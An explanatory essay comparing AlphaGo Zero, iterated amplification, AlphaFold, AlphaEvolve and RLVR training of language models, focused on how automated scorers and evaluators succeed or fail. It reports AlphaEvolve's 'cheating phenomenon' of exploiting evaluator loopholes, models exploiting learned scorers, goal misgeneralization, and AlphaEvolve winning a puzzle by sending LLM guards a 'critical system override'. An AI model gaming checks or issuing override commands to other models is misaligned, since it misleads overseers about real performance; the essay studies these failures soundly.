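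AlexMennen (2018) argues in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that Go strength combines capability and alignment, which alignment researchers try to keep apart. A program could lose because it was aligned but not very capable, so that it tried to win and usually failed. It could also lose because it was capable but misaligned. For example, if a designer gave a powerful search a value network that rated positions arbitrarily, the program would become very good at reaching positions that didn't help it win. Researchers could not tell from an Elo rating which problem was responsible for the losses.

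The second kind of failure can happen to AlphaGo Zero on a small scale. If the network rates a bad position highly, the search will favor moves that lead to it. But searching further ahead reveals that the later positions are worse than predicted, which lowers the estimate. AlexMennen concludes that search improves both capability and alignment, while distillation makes both slightly worse because the network copies the search imperfectly. AlphaGo Zero improved overall because the gains from search were larger than the losses from distillation. On this view, iterated amplification can work with imperfect distillation, but only if the next round of amplification corrects the alignment problems that distillation introduces.

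This standard is better than requiring no loss at all, but it overstates what the search can correct. A search can correct a mistaken estimate only if the network evaluates later positions more accurately. If the network also overrates every later position, the search will not reveal the mistake, and the estimate will change only after lost games. In iterated amplification, the person replaces both the search and the game result, so errors in the person's blind spots are the least likely to be corrected.

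Game results correct AlphaGo Zero's mistakes only in positions that self-play reaches, so weaknesses can remain elsewhere. But the results were not affected by the errors they corrected during training.

### Whether distillation can be safe

Even if amplification worked perfectly, distillation could introduce problems. The person sees how the copies' answers lead to a conclusion, but the model learns only to predict the conclusion. Christiano and colleagues note that the trained model will generally not follow the steps the person used, and may solve the task in a completely different way. This flexibility makes the model faster, but it also allows goal misgeneralization and means that careful human supervision of the steps doesn't guarantee that the model reasons acceptably.

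A commenter on Christiano's post thought making this step safe was the hardest part of the approach. The discussion turned to three techniques Christiano had considered elsewhere: training the model on inputs chosen to make it fail, proving that it has certain properties, and inspecting how it works internally. He thought all three looked very difficult but saw no decisive obstacle.

*An overview of 11 proposals* describes another safeguard, in which Amp(M) oversees M during training as well as giving it answers to imitate. The person in Amp(M) could then use copies of M to look for problems that the answers alone don't reveal. This would catch some errors earlier, but because the person relies on copies of M, the overseer may miss problems that the copies share.

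The commenter's main objection was that developers who accept only distillation they can show to be safe must give up some methods their competitors can use. The commenter imagined OpenAI building a highly capable system as fast as possible, and gave a 5 percent chance that building an equally capable one with safe amplification would take at most twice as long, and a 30 percent chance that it would take at most ten times as long. Christiano had been much more optimistic in 2017, when he put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art reinforcement learning agents at "perhaps as high as 50%".

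The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the commenter assumed a narrow version of the method in which distillation uses only supervised learning. Neither estimate is based on an experiment, and the 2018 results provide little evidence for either. Christiano and colleagues tested their model on new questions from the same five tasks it had trained on, and a model with the wrong goal could have scored as well on those questions as one with the right goal.

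## AlphaFold and objectives taken from measurement

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on laboratory measurements of protein shapes. No program can calculate a protein's shape as reliably as a program can score a finished game of Go, which takes an instant.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Researchers often find the shape by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein, and a single structure can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that laboratories had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known protein sequences.

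AlphaFold 2 (2020) takes a protein's sequence and predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen. It also receives a sequence alignment, which is a set of related sequences from other organisms with matching positions lined up. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, so the alignment contains clues about which parts of the chain lie close together. AlphaFold can also use measured structures of similar proteins when available.

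### Comparing predicted and measured atoms

DeepMind took its training examples from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures, using only those released by the end of April 2018. The main part of AlphaFold's loss compares a predicted structure with the measured one in three steps:

1. Move the predicted structure so that one of its amino acids lies exactly on top of the same amino acid in the measured structure.
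2. Calculate how far each predicted atom is from its measured position, and cap the large distances.
3. Repeat this for every amino acid and average the results.

The loss is the average of min(d(i, k), c) over all atoms i and amino acids k, where d(i, k) is the error for atom i when the structures are lined up on amino acid k, and c is the cap. Suppose three atoms are off by 0.5, 1 and 30 ångströms (Å, a ten-billionth of a meter) and the cap is 10 Å. The average is 3.8 Å with the cap and 10.5 Å without it, so the cap keeps one badly misplaced atom from dominating the training. Lining up the structures on each amino acid also lets the loss penalize mirror images, which comparing distances between atoms would miss.

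AlphaGo Zero could generate more training data by playing more games, but AlphaFold had to learn from structures that laboratories had already solved. To get more training data, Jumper and colleagues used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences and kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75 percent of its examples from these predictions and 25 percent from measured structures. The new network received reduced versions of the sequence alignments given to the early one, so it had to reach the same answer from less information.

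Training AlphaFold on its own predicted structures resembles the distillation step in AlphaGo Zero's loop, and it made the network considerably more accurate. But the predictions had no equivalent of a game result to check them against, so only the measured structures could correct the early network's mistakes.

AlphaFold learns by reproducing examples, as did the networks that imitated human Go players. But its examples are measurements, so what it can learn is limited by their quality and range, not by how well people can predict protein shapes. People still have some influence on the examples, because they interpret the X-ray data and choose which proteins to study. Jumper and colleagues write that AlphaFold predicts the structure "most likely to appear as part of a PDB structure", meaning an entry in the Protein Data Bank. This structure is a proxy for the protein's shape in a living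 cell, where its surroundings may differ.

### The blind test of 2020

Every two years, research groups in the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) predict protein structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet made public, so entrants can't tune their programs to the answers.

At CASP14, from May to July 2020, AlphaFold's median error for protein backbones was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. When Jumper and colleagues included all the atoms, the median errors were 1.5 and 3.5 Å. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5 percent of each structure. This reduces the effect of measurement flaws but can also hide real mistakes.

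AlphaFold was also accurate outside the competition, with a median backbone error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 protein chains that were released after the training cutoff and had no close relative in the training data. It did much worse when its input alignment had fewer than about 30 protein sequences, or when a protein got its shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

### AlphaFold's estimate of its own accuracy

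AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how well the structure around it would match an experiment. The underlying measure, LDDT, is based on the distances between pairs of atoms that are close together in the measured structure. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that LDDT is the average of the fractions of these distances that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If four distances are off by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 Å, the fractions are 25, 50, 75 and 75 percent, and the score is about 56.

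During training, a small part of the network learns to predict this score from the measured structures. It can then estimate the score for proteins whose structures nobody has measured. On 10,795 recent protein chains, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the predicted and actual scores.

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, checked what the score means in practice by comparing predictions with structures in the Protein Data Bank:

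| Confidence score | Median error | Share with an error over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

AlphaFold's confidence score is useful because errors grow steadily as confidence falls. But one in ten of the positions predicted with the highest confidence is still off by more than the width of an atom, which could matter a great deal in drug design.

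### Predictions and experimental maps

An entry in the Protein Data Bank is someone's interpretation of an experiment, so when an AlphaFold prediction differs from an entry, the entry could be wrong. To check this, Terwilliger and colleagues went back to the X-ray data for 102 proteins and made maps of where the electrons were, without using the published structures. They used AlphaFold's predictions to help build the maps, which if anything biased the comparison in AlphaFold's favor.

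The published structures still matched the maps better, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions. Some predictions were slightly bent or had correct parts in the wrong positions relative to each other. Correcting for this raised AlphaFold's average only to 0.67.

The researchers also looked at side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone and often do a protein's chemical work. Among positions with a confidence score of at least 70, 20 percent of AlphaFold's side chains differed substantially from the published structure, and 7 percent clearly conflicted with the experimental data. When the researchers compared pairs of measured structures of the same protein in different crystals, to account for natural variation, the figures were only 6 and 2 percent. AlphaFold's error rate was no lower for the amino acids that the original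 papers had singled out for discussion.

Even so, an imperfect prediction can be good enough for some purposes. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier studies in which researchers searched for molecules that bind to a protein, using either AlphaFold 2's predicted structures or measured ones. Searches with either kind of structure found similar numbers of molecules, of similar quality.

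### Altered binding sites

AlphaFold 3 can also predict how a protein fits together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, which AlphaFold 2 could not do. On a standard set of protein–drug combinations, it placed 80.5 percent of the small molecules within 2 Å of their measured position, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. When given the binding site, it placed 93.2 percent correctly, compared with about 60 percent for a traditional physics-based program. But the article cautions that some test cases may resemble the training data too closely.

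Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this by changing proteins so that a familiar molecule should no longer fit. They began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven of its amino acids have side chains that touch the ATP. The researchers altered all eleven in three ways:

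- **Removal:** they replaced each one with glycine, which has almost no side chain.
- **Packing:** they replaced each one with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the site.
- **Inversion:** they replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and chemical character.

They gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. After removal, all four still put the ATP in its usual place. After packing, some moved it partly out of the way, but all still favored the original site, and several predictions had atoms overlapping. The results for inversion were similar.

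Masters and colleagues then simulated the physics to see whether ATP would leave. It was bound 61 percent of the time in the original protein, 42 percent after removal, and never after packing or inversion. The models were clearly wrong about packing and inversion, but removal is weaker evidence against them, since a molecule that is bound 42 percent of the time may well belong in the site.

The simulations also complicate another test, in which the researchers added small chemical groups to a sugar one at a time to stop it binding. A model called Chai-1 moved the sugar away after the first addition, which Masters and colleagues counted as the expected response. But in their own simulation, the sugar was still bound 81 percent of the time at that stage.

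They then repeated the three changes on 285 protein–molecule combinations using AlphaFold 3. For the original proteins, 78 percent of its confident predictions were correct. After the changes, AlphaFold 3 still put the molecule in its original position in 42 to 52 percent of cases. Nobody simulated all 285 combinations or tested them in a laboratory, so some of those molecules might still bind, but it is unlikely that half of them would after packing or inversion.

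Masters and colleagues suggest an explanation. Changing a few amino acids hardly affects the search for related sequences and structures, so the models receive almost the same supporting information as before. In nature, proteins with similar sequences usually bind similar molecules in similar ways. A model can therefore do very well on natural proteins by relying on their similarity to related proteins, and the training loss creates little pressure to learn the forces involved.

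### Proteins that switch folds

Some natural proteins cause a related problem because they have two stable shapes. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) generated more than 280,000 predictions for such proteins with several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. They found a 35 percent success rate on proteins likely to have been in the training data, and traced some of those successes to memorized structures.

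*AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (2025) describes how AlphaFold typically predicts one shape of a fold-switching protein confidently and often misses the other. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a review from January 2026, reports that AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and other newer models have extended prediction to many more kinds of molecule, but that deep-learning models still often struggle with alternative shapes. A confident prediction can therefore be accurate for one shape and still omit another that the protein takes.

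### Designing proteins against the predictor

Protein designers start from a shape or function and look for a sequence that will produce it. AlphaFold can score a candidate sequence in minutes, far faster than a laboratory can make and test the protein, so it is tempting to judge candidates by their AlphaFold scores instead.

Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, tried this for rings of identical proteins. They started with a random sequence and changed it repeatedly, guided by a score that combined AlphaFold 2's confidence with a measure of symmetry. Within a few hundred steps, they usually had a sequence that AlphaFold confidently predicted would form a symmetric ring.

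Researchers used bacteria to make 150 of these designs. Almost none produced a useful amount of dissolved protein, and none of the few that dissolved slightly had both the right number of parts and the right kind of internal structure. AlphaFold had accepted these sequences, but they were false positives.

The researchers then kept the predicted shapes but discarded the sequences. They used a second network, ProteinMPNN, which proposes sequences for a given shape, to generate 24 to 48 new sequences for each design, and checked the results with AlphaFold. Of 96 new designs tested, 71 produced plenty of protein and at least 21 had the correct number of parts. The median yield rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per liter. Seven designs gave crystal structures, which differed from the predictions by a median of 0.6 Å.

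Both sets of sequences had scored well with AlphaFold, so its score could not distinguish them. But a different predictor, RoseTTAFold 2, predicted the intended shapes with high confidence for nearly all the new sequences, though not for most of the originals. Wicky and colleagues think the difference came from how hard each design method had searched. Suppose AlphaFold wrongly gives a high score to one sequence in a thousand. A designer who checks 30 independent candidates has about a 3 percent chance of finding such a sequence, but a search that takes hundreds of steps toward a higher score can lead straight to one. Language models trained against tests or learned graders can exploit errors in them in the same way.

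AlphaFold works well as a filter for protein designs. Older methods of designing binders, which are proteins made to attach to a chosen target, generally succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* reports that using AlphaFold 2 or RoseTTAFold to check designs made by an older, physics-based method raised the success rate nearly tenfold.

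BindCraft, a design program from 2025, went back to optimizing against AlphaFold, with more safeguards. It calculates which changes to the sequence would most improve AlphaFold's predictions and makes them step by step. ProteinMPNN or a related network then rewrites the parts of the sequence that don't touch the target. According to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, a separate AlphaFold network that was not trained on protein complexes checks the result, as do filters based on physical energy and other properties.

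*One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas, 2025) reports that 10 to 100 percent of designs bound in laboratory tests, depending on the target. McMahon's 2026 lecture on the work, which has the same title, gives an average of 46 percent. The amino acids that touch the target were left as optimization against AlphaFold had chosen them, so such optimization can succeed. These success rates don't show which of the safeguards matters most.

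Other groups' results are also good but uneven. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* tried the program on shorter chains than it was built for, and found strong binders for some sites but none for PD-1/PD-L1, an important target in cancer treatment. In a larger test by Anthropic, Claude models chose and ran open-source design tools, and two contract laboratories made and measured every protein exactly as delivered. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27 percent) bound their targets. Among the designs Claude had ranked first for each target, 49 percent did. The ranking was clearly informative, but only laboratory tests could show which of the first choices worked.

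### The dispute over GNoME and the A-Lab

In materials science, two prominent claims were published before this kind of checking was complete. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) used a system called GNoME to propose 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which they considered the most stable. A neural network predicted each crystal's energy, and a standard quantum-mechanical calculation checked the promising ones. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the crystals. For the rest, "stable" meant only that the calculated energy was low compared with that of competing materials, not that anyone could make the crystal or would find it useful. The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) reviewed the proposals in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found little evidence of compounds that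 were new, credible and useful.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders and took X-ray measurements, and software used the measurements to decide whether each attempt had worked.

Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of them was a new material. They considered the automated analysis of the X-ray data unreliable. The predictions also assumed that each element would keep to its own positions in the crystal, but elements often share positions, and many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials in which this happens. Both the A-Lab and CASP used real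 measurements, but the A-Lab relied on its own software to interpret them, while CASP compared predictions with structures that other laboratories had worked out.

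## Program search guided by an automatic evaluator

GNoME and the A-Lab generated candidates faster than anyone could check them. Some problems in mathematics and computing don't have this bottleneck, because a short program can score a candidate within seconds. Google DeepMind built FunSearch and its successor, AlphaEvolve, for such problems. In both systems, a language model writes programs, and a scoring program, the evaluator, determines which ones to keep.

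### The search loop

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve run the same basic algorithm:

1. A person writes the evaluator and a simple starting program that solves the problem badly.
2. The system shows a language model some of the best programs so far, and the model writes altered versions.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the result.
4. The system adds the high scorers to its collection, where they can serve as examples in later rounds, and returns to step 2.

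A search like this can get stuck on small variations of one idea. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve balances high scores against variety in features such as program length. The language model doesn't change during the search, so the discoveries stay in the collection of programs, whereas AlphaGo Zero distilled its discoveries into a network.

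Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, explain why it can help to alter programs instead of solutions. Suppose the goal is a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no loops of three or four links. An ordinary search would add or remove one link at a time, which takes far less computation than calling a language model. But the best network can be described by a short program, while many of the messy networks where an ordinary search gets stuck cannot.

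For most of their problems, the researchers had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a solution themselves. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore produce millions of quick attempts.

FunSearch rewrote a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its language model, while AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

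People still choose the problem, write the evaluator and give advice, though nobody judges the individual programs. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s whose sums over every second term, every third term and so on stay between −2 and 2. Without advice, it reached length 200. When the researchers suggested a type of sequence to try, it reached 380 in the same time. In another experiment, it was enough to tell AlphaEvolve that a better solution existed.

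Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), by contrast, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Those months include repeated revisions, so the two accounts aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that people now apply much of their judgment to the evaluator instead of the outputs, rewriting it after seeing which flawed solutions it accepts.

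### A cap set, a multiplication method and a scheduling rule

Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2024) introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Their best-known result is a large cap set, which is a set of points with no three on a line. Each point has eight coordinates, each of them 0, 1 or 2, and three points lie on a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. The largest previously known set had 496 points, and FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512.

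To check the new set, a computer takes each of its 130,816 pairs of points, works out the one point that would complete a line, and confirms that the set doesn't contain it. A set passes this check if and only if it contains no complete line.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, because it needs 7 multiplications instead of 8 for 2-by-2 matrices and is applied twice. Saving one multiplication matters because programs can split large matrices into blocks and use the method repeatedly. Anyone can confirm that the new method works by expanding the algebra.

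In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov and colleagues (2025) also used their system to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. They report that the new rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads, so its score was a proxy for performance on future ones, and Google had to measure the gain again after deployment. No one outside Google has verified the figure.

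### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from the mathematical literature. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. It also fell short on some, including the last two in this selection:

| Problem | Best result from other methods | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 |
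| Points on a 64-by-64 grid with no isosceles triangle (more is better) | 110 | 112 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (smaller is better) | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Length of the sequence of +1s and −1s (longer is better) | 1,160 | 380 |
| Chance that three random numbers add up to less than twice a fourth (higher is better) | 0.401 | 0.389 |

The cases where AlphaEvolve matched a known result are weaker evidence than those where it improved on one. For several classical inequalities, it guessed the right answer within a round or two, apparently because the language model recognized the problem. When the researchers hid the purpose of a problem about prime numbers, AlphaEvolve reached a bound of 0.938, short of the 0.993 that the mathematician Sylvester reached in the nineteenth century. Other matches came from failed attempts to disprove conjectures, as expected if the conjectures are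 true.

A new record can't come from memory, but it may depend as much on how hard people had tried before as on the system's ability. In one problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve raised a bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584. Mathematicians soon raised it to 1.1731 with methods closer to the original ones. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements by conventional means. They found AlphaEvolve best at combining standard ideas in ways nobody had had time to try, and probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

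This kind of search also usually establishes only one bound on an answer. An arrangement of 593 spheres proves that 593 is possible, but the best proven upper limit is 868. Lowering that limit requires a proof about every possible arrangement, which another example can't provide.

### The cheating phenomenon

AlphaEvolve sometimes scored well without solving the problem, which Georgiev and colleagues call the "cheating phenomenon". In the first problem they tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated integrals numerically. It always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited errors in the estimates and earned impossibly high scores.

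The same thing can happen when a condition must hold everywhere but the evaluator checks only some points. Suppose a designer wants the smallest c for which f(x) = x² − x + c is positive for every x from 0 to 1. The function is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals c − 1/4, so c must be greater than 0.25. But the evaluator checks only 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and therefore accepts any c above 2/9, or about 0.222. A search for the smallest c will go straight to the gap between 0.222 and 0.25. With c = 0.23, the values are:

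| x | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0.23 | 0.008 | −0.02 | 0.008 | 0.23 |
| Checked? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Adding 1/2 to the list would fix this example. But if the search allows more complicated functions, it can still find one with a narrow dip between any two checked points.

One fix is to calculate the minimum exactly. Since f(x) = (x − 1/2)² + c − 1/4 and a square is never negative, the minimum is c − 1/4. For c = 23/100, an evaluator that works in fractions gets −1/50 and rejects the function. Fractions prevent rounding errors but would not help an evaluator that still checked only four points, so the calculation also has to cover the whole range.

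Most functions don't have such a simple formula for their minimum. Interval arithmetic handles many of them by calculating with ranges of numbers and rounding each range outward. When x lies between a and b, with both between 0 and 1, f(x) must lie between a² − b + c and b² − a + c. For c = 0.23 and x from 0.495 to 0.505, this gives a range from about −0.030 to −0.010. The evaluator rejects the function because it is negative on that whole interval.

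For c = 0.3, the evaluator can prove that the function is positive everywhere by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into 25 equal pieces and finding a lower bound above zero on each. The value c = 0.26 is also valid, but the evaluator can't confirm it with the same pieces because the bounds are too loose near the middle. The evaluator is then sound but incomplete. Smaller pieces would solve this but require more computation.

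Georgiev and colleagues faced the same trade-off. For one problem, they tried both a fast evaluator that made rounding errors and a slower one that used exact fractions. For the touching spheres, they ran the search with rounded numbers until the remaining overlap was tiny, then proved that an exact arrangement exists nearby. Some of their other results, on spreading points evenly over a sphere, are very precise candidates that still lack this kind of proof.

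An evaluator with loopholes does less damage in this kind of search than in training, because a sound evaluator can check the final result, so the worst outcome is a wasted search.

The researchers made another mistake that exact arithmetic would not have prevented. They wanted to find the smallest possible number of triangles in a network for every density of links. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, and the evaluator plotted them as points, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area scored better. But the true curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to exploit this and beat the theoretical best score. The researchers replaced the straight lines with limits that are valid between the points, and the search then converged on the right answer.

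They caught the error quickly because another mathematician had already proved what the best possible score was. If the problem had still been open, the same result might have looked like a discovery.

Language models inside an evaluator create further loopholes. In a logic puzzle about three guards and three doors, the researchers had cheap language models play the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the guards misunderstood its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then tried to manipulate the guards, and finally won $110 every time by announcing a "critical system override" that ordered them to tell the truth, which meant they were no longer following the rules of the puzzle.

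### HorizonMath and later systems

Other groups have since built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. The method therefore doesn't depend on Google's software, though the two systems did not have the same computing budget.

In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) use evaluators to test models on HorizonMath, their benchmark of 113 problems, most of them unsolved. The benchmark first appeared in March 2026, and most leading models score under 10 percent on it. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced three solutions that either settle an open question or improve on the best published result.

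When a problem asks for an object, such as a better packing, the evaluator checks that it has every required property. Most of the problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only calculate approximately. The evaluator then compares the formula's value with the known value, to 20 digits where that many are available. The prompt shows the model at most five digits, to discourage it from fitting a formula to the answer. If the other 15 digits behaved like random ones, a billion wrong formulas would have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a match.

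Two numbers can agree closely without being equal, so Wang and colleagues treat a formula that passes as a strong conjecture until someone proves it. A model could also cheat by computing the number directly and presenting the result as a formula. To prevent this, another language model checks each answer for forbidden methods, so the evaluator is not entirely mechanical.

### Inspecting a program or construction

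Commentators could not tell whether AlphaGo's slack moves were mistakes or a safe way to win. The reasons for a move lie in millions of network parameters and a search that nobody can follow in full. A cap set is much easier to assess, because anyone can check it without trusting the system that found it or following its search. The same is true of a counterexample. Wang and colleagues mention one that Claude Fable 5 found to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when systems of polynomials can be reversed, and checking it takes only algebra.

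People can also learn from such outputs. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which values satisfied a certain inequality about polynomials, and used AlphaEvolve to check. Its results suggested that the true range was larger. When the researchers looked at the polynomials it had used, they realized they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions. They proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

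In a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction in three dimensions. Google's Deep Think model proved that it worked, and AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, translated the proof into a form a computer could check. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked them by hand.

This advantage shrinks as the outputs grow. AlphaEvolve's best function for one problem has 50,000 steps, and its search programs are often hard to interpret even when the objects they find are easy to check. Novikov and colleagues preferred a readable scheduling rule to a neural network partly because engineers could understand and debug it. But even engineers who understand the code can't tell from it alone how the rule will perform on future jobs.

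A program can also pass every test without working in general. The researchers asked for a way to tile square grids of any size but scored only grids whose side was a perfect square, such as 25 or 36. One resulting program was optimal for those sizes but inconsistent for the rest. Li (2026) argues in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that passing an evaluator supports only the claim that a candidate meets the stated constraints.

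It is easy to claim more than that even when the evaluator has made no mistake. In another problem, AlphaEvolve looked for sets of numbers whose pairwise sums and products take few different values. Its sets did slightly better than the standard construction. After studying the construction, the researchers concluded that AlphaEvolve had not found a better method for large sets, because the gain came from the modest size of its sets and would disappear as they grew.

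## Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards in language models

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model using automatic checks similar to those in AlphaEvolve's search, which leaves its language model unchanged. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the name to Tülu 3, a training recipe for language models, and write that the method now underlies most open reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before answering.

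### Eight answers to one question

RLVR repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, each with its own reasoning.
2. A program checks each final answer, usually by comparing it with a known answer or by running tests, and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training procedure calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the group's average.
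4. The procedure adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and six numbers are multiples of both, so the right answer is 47. The model writes eight answers. Two end in 47, and the other six count the shared multiples twice and end in 53.

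The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation:

right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73

wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training then makes the two right answers more likely, along with every step of their reasoning. One of them might have counted 34 multiples of 3 and 19 of 5, two mistakes that cancel out. Training would reinforce that flawed reasoning as strongly as the correct argument.

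*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this calculation as part of an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The usual alternative trains a second network, often about as large as the language model, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of computation. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model's probabilities.

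The advantages depend on how many of the eight answers are right:

| Right answers | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A correct answer affects training more when few of the eight answers to a question are correct. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

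### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), published in *Nature* that September, describes how it was trained. The researchers started with a 671-billion-parameter model trained to predict text, and skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate curated answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding or logic, and a program checked them and rewarded the correct ones. A second reward of equal weight encouraged the model to mark where its reasoning ended and its answer began.

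The researchers chose not to use a neural network to score these tasks, because they had found that models learn to exploit such scorers in large training runs. Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. It reached 86.7 percent when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. The last two scores were above the average for human contestants, which is much lower than the best contestants' scores.

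The model's answers also became longer. It increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches, although the reward covered only the final answer and the format. It may have started learning these habits before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some web pages in it included answers from OpenAI's models.

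### Comparison with AlphaZero

| | AlphaZero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random network | Model trained on 14.8 trillion word fragments |
| Source of practice | Games against itself | Fixed set of questions |
| Reward | Result under the rules | Correct final answer or passed tests, plus format |
| Search during training | Tree search before every move | None |
| Human grading of each output | None | None |

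Both systems learned from outcomes that a program could score. A program can score any chess game by applying the rules, but someone had to supply a known answer or a set of tests for each of DeepSeek's questions. This limits training to questions that people can already answer, except for questions that are easy to construct but hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes, and training can then reward a model for recovering them from the product.

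Unlike self-play, RLVR can't start from a random network. A language model with random parameters would write gibberish, every answer would score zero, and GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. Pretraining on human text gives a language model a great deal of knowledge, but also human mistakes that AlphaZero never learned.

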